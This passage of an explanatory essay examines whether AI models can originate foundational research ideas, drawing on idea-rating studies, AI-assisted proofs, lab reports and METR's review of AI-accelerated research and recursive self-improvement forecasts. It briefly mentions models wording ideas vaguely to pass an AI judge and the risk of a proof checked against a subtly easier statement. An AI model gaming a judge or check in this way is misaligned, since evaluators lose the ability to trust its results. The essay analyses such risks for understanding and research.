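The subject may partly explain the difference. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so an agent can confirm that its proof is complete, whereas an experiment on a new alarm may turn out to be too small or to use the wrong data. In mathematics, for example, an unreleased Claude model proved in August 2026 that more than 66% of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie where the hypothesis places them. The previous bound was about 42%. The person who asked the model to try had no mathematical training. Mathematicians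 condensed the argument, a proof assistant checked it, and someone else later reached the same bound by a different method.

The projects were also judged differently. Experts read the two machine learning papers closely and rejected them, but nobody has yet examined most of the swarms' drafts that closely. A proof assistant can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem is new or useful. Checking is already a burden elsewhere. In a survey of 637 scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

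Gusev and Bernal Neira released the material as it stood on 25 September 2026, so other researchers have had less than two weeks to use it.

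## Whether models can originate research ideas

Experts thought the Opus 4.8 agents had started from reasonable hypotheses and then handled them badly. Other researchers have tested models' ideas separately from the work of carrying them out, by asking experts to rate the ideas or by comparing them with what people later published. The results in machine learning are mixed. In mathematics, a model has helped to prove the subject's most famous open conjecture. Whether AI systems can produce foundational advances in machine learning depends heavily on whether that success can be repeated there.

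### Ratings before and after the work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto ran a blind comparison with more than 100 researchers in language processing. Forty-nine of them each wrote a proposal on one of seven topics, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that reviewers couldn't recognise the author by the prose. On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers rated the agent's ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84. They thought the agent's ideas were slightly less feasible.

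The comparison somewhat favored the model, because most of the human writers came up with a new idea for the study instead of submitting their best one. Only about 200 of the 4,000 short ideas the model generated per topic were distinct.

A year later the same three researchers published *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). In this study, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, spending more than 100 hours on the experiments and writing a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Ratings fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. This eliminated the model's lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

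Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so neither study is good evidence about the models of late 2026. The method would still be a problem with newer models, because reviewers can reward a proposed idea for sounding new and only find out how good it is when somebody tries it.

### Pricing the hints

A different approach is to ask whether a model could have come up with a real idea before reading about it. If the chance is tiny, sampling the model until it succeeds would take far too long. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, instead measure how much help the model needs. Their procedure resembles the game of Twenty Questions:

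1. The model being tested, which hasn't seen the target paper, asks a multiple-choice question and gives each possible answer a probability.
2. A second model, the guide, has a summary of the paper and picks an answer.
3. If the chosen answer had probability p, the first model pays −log₂ p bits. An answer with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth costs 3.
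4. After enough questions the first model submits an idea, and a third model judges whether it matches the paper's.

An example is ResNet, the 2015 image network that introduced the residual connections now found in transformers. The first question is which field the idea belongs to, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.45 to language, 0.30 to computer vision and 0.25 to robotics. The guide picks computer vision, which supplies 1.74 bits of information. Two more answers bring the total to 7.38 bits, and the model then proposes the right idea.

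Now suppose the model plays alone and draws each answer at random from its own probabilities. It will give the same three answers with a probability of 2^(−7.38), or about 1 in 167. In general, if K is the total cost of a guided run, then

$$P(\text{idea without help}) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[2^{-K}\right]$$

This is a lower bound because the model might also reach the idea through other questions and answers. The ResNet numbers are invented, so they don't show that a model would have found ResNet in 2015.

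For the real test, Wen and colleagues used 87 papers from May to September 2026 that had each topped the daily list of papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They screened out any that a model could recall from the title. To match, an idea had to contain the paper's central object and the mechanism that defines it. Claude Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits per paper, Claude Opus 5 needed 70.4, GPT-6 Astra 71.6 and GLM 5.3, an open model, 102.4. Choosing one of the three leading models at random for each attempt lowers the median to 55.8 bits, because each does well on different papers.

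Opus 5 succeeded on 74 papers, and its average cost breaks down like this:

| What the answers supplied | Bits |
|---|---|
| Field of research | 11.6 |
| Type of contribution | 3.5 |
| Missing key terms | 43.7 |
| Everything else | 13.4 |
| Total | 72.2 |

Most of the help was for concepts the model hadn't guessed. Nearly half of the 43.7 bits came from exchanges in which the guide had to reveal the first two letters of a missing phrase.

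### What 69.9 bits means

A figure of 69.9 bits means the model has at least about a one in 10²¹ chance of producing one particular paper. A model could have a tiny chance of producing any particular idea and still produce good ideas every time. If it knew a million good ideas and produced each equally often, it would produce any given one about once in a million attempts, which corresponds to 20 bits. Wen and colleagues make the same point about text, noting that a model can write an excellent page even though that exact page was extremely improbable. Their main comparison is between models, so it is unclear whether 69.9 bits is a lot by human standards.

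The bound can also be very loose. Mixing the three models made the guaranteed chance 18,000 times larger without improving any of them. When GLM 5.3 replaced GLM 5.2, which has the same pretrained base, the number of bits needed under an easier standard of matching fell from 100.6 to 53.4 on an earlier set of 40 papers. The measure is useful for comparing models, but it changes too much with post-training for any number of bits to mark the point at which a model becomes original.

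Language models also did all of the assessment. Opus 5 wrote the summaries, Claude Fable 5 was the guide and GPT-5.5 was the judge. Wen and colleagues noticed that some submitted ideas were worded vaguely, which makes a match easier, but they noticed no worse attempts to exploit the judge. The judge did allow some latitude. When the target was SkillNet, a shared library of skills for AI agents, it passed a proposal for a shared library organised by a hierarchy of skills. The proposal missed that SkillNet creates skills automatically from sources such as GitHub.

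SkillNet is infrastructure, which also shows how far the test is from foundational ideas. Papers that top a popularity list probably follow current trends more closely than most. The only paper that no model recovered even in outline was the technical report on Kimi K3, which combines many techniques. The number of bits therefore partly measures how much there is to specify, which is different from depth, since a foundational idea like "use attention and drop recurrence" takes very few bits to state.

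### Research taste

A model that occasionally produces a brilliant idea must still recognise it among its others. This requires research taste, the ability to judge, before running an experiment, which problems and ideas are worth pursuing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability by comparing models with whole research communities. Agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, and the study compared these with about 11,600 papers that people published in the first eight months of 2026.

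The comparison splits every idea into five features: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A feature of a human paper counts as matched if at least one of the most similar proposals shares it. Each match is weighted by −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that feature, so rarer matches count for more. If half of the human papers share a contribution type with a similar paper and one in 16 shares a research plan, a match on the plan counts four times as much as a match on the type.

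On average the models reached 26% of the human level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. They did much better on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches and plans. The human level is itself low, because people's papers match one another on only 10.5 to 13.9% of the weighted features. Here are some of the scores for machine learning systems, as percentages:

| Source of ideas | Match with human papers | Diversity |
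|---|---|---|
| People's papers from 2026 | 13.56 | 84.97 |
| Llama 4 Scout, free choice | 4.32 | 34.91 |
| Llama 4 Scout, assigned topics and sight of other proposals | 5.95 | 71.64 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, free choice | 1.36 | 16.88 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, assigned topics and sight of other proposals | 2.32 | 53.28 |

When agents running on the same model could choose freely, they mostly proposed similar ideas. Zhong and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found the same similarity within models and even between different ones. Assigning topics largely removed the similarity, but the variety then came from the researchers' list of topics rather than from the models. Assigned topics hardly helped the agents find the approaches that people took. Populations of agents up to 17 times larger also levelled off well below the human score.

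In the table, Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, matched human papers better than a Gemini model released in July 2026. More generally, the two models trained before 2026 matched more ideas than the later ones, even though the later models might have seen the answers in training. Leaked answers therefore don't explain the scores. Either newer models have become worse at anticipating research, or high scores reflect something other than good ideas. For example, vaguer proposals may match more easily. At least four of the six models are light versions or more than a year old, so the averages don't describe the strongest models.

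People also had the advantage of newer information. Someone who published in August 2026 could respond to work from February, while the agents saw nothing after December 2025. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this difference but don't adjust the human level for it.

A proposal that matches no human paper may still be a good idea that nobody has had yet. To test this, experts reviewed the models' proposals and real papers without knowing which were which. The proposals trailed the real papers least in presentation and most in expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worst of all. This is decent evidence that the models weren't ahead of the field. However, like the reviewers in 2024, the experts were predicting success, and nobody ran the experiments. Experts can also mark down an idea because it is unfamiliar.

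Any benchmark that rewards agreement with later papers tends to score foundational ideas too low. In early 2017, several groups were replacing recurrence with convolutions. A proposal for another convolutional translation model would have matched more of that year's papers than a proposal for one that used only attention. HindSight, a benchmark by Jiang, scores ideas by their later impact. This would correct the problem if the judge recognised that the attention-only proposal resembled "Attention Is All You Need", the most influential of these papers.

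Another benchmark, Reconstruction, gives a model a paper's bibliography and asks it for the paper's idea. The bibliography is a big hint, because selecting the relevant prior work can be part of having the idea. The reference list of "Attention Is All You Need" includes both Bahdanau's attention and Parikh's model without recurrence, and choosing those two papers out of thousands was part of the invention. Reconstruction provides this help freely, whereas *Priced Guidance* does count such help against the model.

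Models can't yet judge ideas reliably either. Zhong and colleagues cite studies from 2026 in which models disagreed with experts about novelty, did worse than experts at comparing proposals, and rated unsound ideas as sound. Human reviewers also disagree with one another, but a laboratory that lets a model choose among thousands of its own ideas depends entirely on that model's judgement.

### Testing a model that hasn't read the answer

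The clearest test of whether a model can originate a foundational idea would be to train it only on text from before that idea appeared. Developers could, for example, train a model on text up to early 2017 and ask it to design a better translation system. That text would cover attention and Parikh's result, both of which Uszkoreit's group knew about.

Testing whether a model trained only on text from before the transformer's publication in 2017 could invent it would be hard. Post-training can leak the answer because its examples were written later, often by people who know about the transformer. The prompt can leak it too, since "could a translator work without recurrence?" contains most of the idea. Measuring the information in such hints in bits and deducting it from the model's score would deal with that. If the model failed, the reason would be unclear, because less text existed in 2017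 and a model trained only on it might be weak at everything. A success would be impressive, but it would be a rediscovery, as when AutoML-Zero rediscovered gradient descent.

Existing tests cover parts of this. The two older models in *IdeaTaste* could not have read the 2026 papers, but those papers are mostly ordinary. A team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory includes "historical rediscovery" in a benchmark of 265 tasks from 50 papers in ten disciplines. The team's own system, described in *Sage-Taiyi* (2026), scored 54.0 overall, against 47.9 for the second AI Scientist. Memory could account for part of such a score unless the underlying models finished training before the 50 papers appeared.

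### The record in mathematics

When OpenAI released attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026, it warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". Much of the later work avoids this difficulty by using Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly ½. The zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In August, after Claude's partial result on these zeros, Anthropic had said it did not expect the methods to lead to a full proof (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped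 Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library.) Dozens of people had compiled the files without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem is exactly Mathlib's standard statement of the hypothesis, which rules out the most likely trick, proving something subtly easier. Several separate checkers accepted the whole proof, and two of those checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false one.

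Andrew Sutherland of MIT published checks that also cover the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a related family, Dirichlet L-functions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof is almost certainly correct, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance.

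Other results of 2026 have had less complete checks:

| Result | Checking reported |
|---|---|
| Nine problems posed by Paul Erdős, solved by Google DeepMind's systems | Proofs verified in Lean |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, where a fluid's motion breaks down in finite time (OpenAI) | Results formulated in Lean by OpenAI; no formal recognition by late November |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | About 42% of the main results in Lean soon after release |

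The first row comes from IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), and the Lean status in the second row comes from the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, about one for every 11 problems, and that most took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error and revised 14 others. At that point, more than half of the main results had no formal proof.

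IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. Mathematicians had not confirmed the proof when the manuscripts came out. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above ⅞. Alpöge's proof now establishes this independently, since ½ is below ⅞, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's own argument was sound.

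### Who had the mathematical ideas

A proof that passes Lean's checks may still be old or easy. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) describes two embarrassing announcements from 2025. OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but the model had found overlooked solutions on the internet. The company Harmonic then announced a solution to another Erdős problem. That proof passed a formal check, but the model had solved an easier version of the problem, which existed because Erdős had left out a condition in two of his papers.

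Nobody could have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the internet, but the credit is harder to divide here. Alpöge says he steered the project towards a promising approach over months of work. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes one specific idea that he attributes to Claude, the choice of length for a chain of constructions called theta lifts. He also admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He works for the company that makes Claude, which had floated on the stock market the day before, so independent evidence would be welcome. But if his account is roughly right, Claude supplied important ideas that its expert partner had not fully mastered. The account is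 much weaker evidence that Claude could have chosen the approach alone.

The origin of the Navier–Stokes proof is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says that OpenAI used the same approach he and Alpöge had been following, which builds on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. Critics also accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which the company strongly denies. If Buckmaster is right, people devised the main strategy, however much of the proof the agents wrote.

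OpenAI's other results may be better evidence that models can originate ideas without human help, because OpenAI used one fixed procedure for most of them. But it didn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't check how much guidance they contained. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI reports that one of its earlier results, an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Erdős released in May, has already inspired further work by other people.

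### Whether this carries over to machine learning

The mathematical results make it hard to argue that language models can only repeat what they have read. However, the models produced those results under unusually favourable conditions, some of which machine learning lacks.

Since Riemann posed his problem in 1859, mathematicians have known exactly what a solution would have to prove. But the goal of finding "something better than the transformer" leaves open what it should be better at, at which scale and at what cost. A large part of inventing reinforcement learning from human preferences was seeing that the problem was worth solving, which Claude and OpenAI's model didn't have to do for the famous conjectures.

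Results are also harder to check in machine learning than in mathematics. A proof checker essentially never accepts a wrong proof, but the results of a training run are noisy. Suppose a model proposes 4,000 changes to the transformer, as many as the problems OpenAI posed, and four of them are real improvements. If a test wrongly favours one useless change in 20, about 200 useless changes will pass along with the four good ones. Without further testing, about 98% of the apparent improvements would be false.

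Repeated testing can fix this. A second round on the 204 survivors would leave about ten useless changes, and a third would usually leave one or none. The runs need not be expensive, since the first tests of the transformer and Adam were small. This weakens the argument that machine learning ideas are too expensive to check, at least for a first test.

Repeating small runs doesn't remove their bias against changes that help only at scale. A finished proof has no comparable problem, since its validity doesn't depend on how many people read it. A model could therefore generate machine learning ideas as good as its mathematical ones and still need large training runs to tell which ones are good.

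Proofs about machine learning would not get around this, since Adam trains networks well despite its faulty convergence proof.

Theoretical physics has an early example of AI-assisted research that no program can quickly check. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page approach to quantum gravity he had developed with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. He claims it gives finite answers where earlier calculations gave infinite ones. According to IO+, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the paper a publicity stunt. Other physicists will have to work through all 83 pages to settle the dispute.

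## Who supplies the ideas inside AI laboratories

A few companies do much of the most expensive machine learning research, and their staff now use agents all day on private code. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's daily agent use would have cost about $2,400 at list prices. If AI systems are starting to supply important ideas in the field, the first signs could well appear inside these companies, but outsiders learn mostly what the companies choose to disclose.

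### Credit for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6.2 Astra and, on the same day, a report on how its researchers use agents, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. For this report, researchers described who had come up with the core ideas behind the new model and behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) gives their answers by team:

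| Team | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | People had every core idea | Some ideas developed in conversation with Codex |
| Post-training | People had every core idea | People had every core idea |
| Safety monitoring | People had every core idea | People had every core idea |

One pretraining researcher credited Codex, OpenAI's agent software, with key insights during their joint work. Another said the main idea was their own, but that it started to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

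This is the most direct evidence available on who has the ideas in a leading laboratory, and it changed within a single release, but the change is small. Both researchers described a shared effort rather than an idea that Codex had alone. A "key insight" might be a new principle or the reason a familiar method was failing.

The answers also lag behind the agents' current abilities, because researchers settle many of a model's core ideas months before its release. The answers about GPT-6 Astra therefore partly describe work with the weaker agents of early 2026. Pretraining may have changed first because it has a clear score, the loss, while post-training and safety depend more on judgement. Agents have generally done best where somebody has already defined the score.

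### How far to trust the researchers' accounts

The evidence about who supplies the ideas consists of what individual researchers remember. OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computation. These answers suggest that the agents are very useful, but they are not evidence of who had the ideas.

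People can misjudge what AI did for them. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. They believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools were much weaker than today's, and the trial measured speed, so we can't infer from it whether people remembering where an idea came from are likely to give AI too much or too little credit.

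Researchers build careers on their ideas, which gives them a motive to remember an idea as their own, but they also work for a company that sells the agent, which gives them a motive to credit it. The first motive is probably stronger for a core idea, so a researcher who credits Codex with one gives up something valuable. That makes the two accounts from the pretraining team somewhat more convincing than the claims that people had every idea.

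A question about core ideas also misses small ones. An agent could have supplied a hundred useful refinements to GPT-6 Astra without anyone mentioning them in answer to that question, just as few people would name RMSNorm if asked for the ideas behind the transformer.

OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than the agents at choosing what to work on. Infobae reports complaints that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", which people have to check closely before scaling it up. One pretraining researcher said they were better at telling which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

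### What the agents do on their own

OpenAI's figures for completed tasks are much more precise than its evidence about ideas. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates differ widely between kinds of work:

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
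| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication and 58% for analysis.

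OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from a change in the tasks that researchers give to agents. Suppose that agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring makes up a tenth of their work and serving code the rest, they succeed 30% of the time overall. If monitoring grows to four tenths, the overall rate rises to 47%, even though the agents are no better at either kind of task. A change in tasks could also make the improvement look smaller than it is, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder work. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026), describes such a shift towards longer and higher-level tasks.

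According to the September report, OpenAI at the time used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If agents fail more often on tasks whose outcome is hard to judge, which seems likely for open-ended research, the published success rates are too high for research as a whole.

In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so it is compatible with a success rate of 35% on tasks of less than a day. It also doesn't require original ideas. OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas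 to pursue.

OpenAI sorted agent-written text by stage of research and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. This fits the researchers' accounts, but the amount of text is a poor measure of ideas, since even a foundational idea may take only one sentence to state.

### The High threshold for self-improvement

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks. The card classifies Astra as the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, does not meet the threshold.

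A model can reach the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the rules the company uses to classify dangerous abilities, without being able to invent its successor. The 2025 version sets that level at a benefit equal to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. In an internal poll that made almost the same comparison, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae.

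The High threshold doesn't require original ideas, though a good engineer may well have them. An assistant who quickly and reliably builds whatever the researchers think of would be enough. The next level in the 2025 framework, Critical, requires fully automated AI research. A model could reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, which would surely include having ideas. It could also reach it by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row, but this is a test of speed and doesn't specify where the ideas come from.

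### Anthropic's index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. That share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. No measured task ran entirely without people, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks.

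A person's instruction to an agent may already contain the idea. If Uszkoreit had told an agent in 2016 to build a translation system from self-attention without recurrence, and the agent had done the rest, the agent would have led most of the work. People would still credit Uszkoreit with the central idea. However, the agent might have had to invent scaled dot-product attention, and the index would not count either idea separately. The 52-fold speed-up of training code that Clark reports has a similar limitation, because people chose the goal and the score.

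Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but acknowledges that large gaps remain in choosing goals.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It received test scores for unreleased models, records of computation, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its findings at length. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same.)

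METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is now roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

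METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but calls that number very uncertain. At 80%, AI would account for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and other causes for 0.2. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

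METR acknowledges that the review has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate general improvement. The earlier rate of progress may also have been unusually low, which would make an ordinary rate look like an acceleration. OpenAI's figures show much less acceleration. On its own version of Epoch's index, progress since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year, 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates since late 2024. The companies use different tests and starting periods, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they are a good reason not to apply the 1.9 figure to the whole industry.

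Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls and interviews, users of the best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

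Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead based his estimate on the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He argues that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa says that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

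### Why faster progress doesn't identify the source of ideas

Suppose a group spends 30% of its time choosing ideas and 70% coding and testing them, and agents then make the coding and testing three times as fast. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 30 + 23 = 53, so the group finishes 1.9 times as many projects in the same time. If those projects are as good as before, progress is 1.9 times as fast, and the whole increase is due to AI even though people supplied every idea.

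Staff told METR's reviewers that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and that fully autonomous contributions matter less, though METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

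A company's short-term rate of progress could also hide a foundational idea from an AI agent. If an agent had proposed the transformer, the company's rate of progress that month would have looked the same, because the idea would have needed months of development and its advantage would have grown only as people used more computation on it.

The example also shows how ideas could become the bottleneck. If agents did all the coding and testing instantly, each project would still take 30 days, so the group would be at most 3.3 times as fast. Whether agents could also choose ideas would then matter a great deal. But they might help without being original, because a group that can test ten times as many ideas can choose them less carefully.

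### Ideas that form in conversation

The pretraining researcher whose idea worked only after a suggestion from Codex resembles Uszkoreit, whose self-attention system improved greatly once Shazeer joined. Codex would deserve credit like Shazeer's if its change was as important to the new method as scaled dot-product attention was to the transformer, but not if it only found a better step size.

Credit is harder to divide when a researcher selects from an AI system's suggestions. Suppose Codex made 20 suggestions and the researcher recognised the one that worked. By picking one option out of 20, the researcher supplied log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information. But Codex produced the suggestion, which the researcher may never have thought of. A person who has 20 ideas and lets a colleague choose among them would normally get credit for the one that succeeds, but probably less than someone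 who proposed only that idea and insisted on it.

Conversations with an agent do have one advantage over conversations in a corridor, which is that they can leave a transcript. A company could use it for an experiment:

1. Cut the transcript just before the agent's suggestion and run the model from there 100 times. If the same idea appears in 90 of the runs, it was not a lucky accident.
2. Remove the researcher's earlier hints and run the model another 100 times. If the idea disappears, the hints were essential.
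3. Give the shortened transcript to other researchers. If most of them think of the idea too, the agent only arrived first.

The *Priced Guidance* method could quantify the second step by measuring how many bits the hints supplied. The results might depend heavily on the model's settings, and the experiment would miss any thinking the researcher did away from the keyboard, but it would still be better evidence than memory. It would also be cheap compared with a training run, so a company that wants others to believe its account of who had the ideas could reasonably do it.

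### What secrecy hides

Outsiders can't answer the five questions for an unpublished method, because they have no description of it.

Anthropic has some of the missing evidence. The data it showed METR included records attributing progress to specific members of staff, and internal documents on autonomous research contributions. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish said that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. This concern is reasonable, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

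Secrecy could hide evidence for either side. A laboratory might already use a foundational idea that came from an agent, or its unpublished progress might consist entirely of human ideas and faster engineering. Companies also have mixed incentives, because impressive automation attracts both investors and regulators. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares during METR's review. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

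Because laboratories don't publish everything, the lack of a published foundational advance by an AI system is therefore weaker evidence that none has been made. Google, for example, had used AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for over a year before announcing it. However, large ideas are hard to keep secret for long. OpenAI disclosed few details of how it trained o1, but DeepSeek published a working method of its own in 2025. If an agent had found something two years ago that was as useful as the transformer, a rival would probably have found a version of it by now, or a former employee would have taken the idea elsewhere. But an advance from the past six months could easily still be secret.

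### Forecasts

OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In its September report, OpenAI described strong progress towards this goal, having just met its target for the research intern on time. Meeting that target is only moderately good evidence that it will meet the next one, because an intern carries out tasks that other people have defined, while a researcher also has to find questions worth asking. OpenAI's staff still think the agents are weak at this. OpenAI says that the automated researcher would work under human supervision, so people might still choose the most important ideas even if OpenAI meets its 2028 target.

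Clark estimates a roughly 60% chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He bases this on his argument about ordinary engineering, so the forecast could come true without a machine making a foundational advance.

Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, gives earlier dates. He extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data on automation and finds that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks are similar to the ones Claude already leads, but they are probably harder, since people tend to hand over the easiest work first, and choosing goals would be among the last tasks left.

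Cautious forecasts have also been wrong. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which is below the bottom of METR's interval for Anthropic's benchmark scores. Thezvi also reports that Anthropic warned in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

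The acceleration can sustain itself only if research tools improve faster than the problems get harder. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note that METR lists among its publications. To use invented numbers, suppose that each generation of models makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next generation takes 1.3 times as much work to develop, it will arrive in 1.3 ÷ 1.5 = 87% of the time that the last one took, and progress will keep accelerating. If it takes 1.6 times as much work, it will need 107% of the time, and progress will slow down. A foundational idea could reduce the work that the next generation needs, so a shortage of such ideas might determine whether progress accelerates or slows.

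Other researchers expect much slower progress. In October 2025, before any of the models discussed in this section existed, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy predicted that artificial general intelligence was about a decade away. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. Even if he is right, a language model might find a better optimiser or attention layer, because that requires a much narrower range of abilities than human-level intelligence does.
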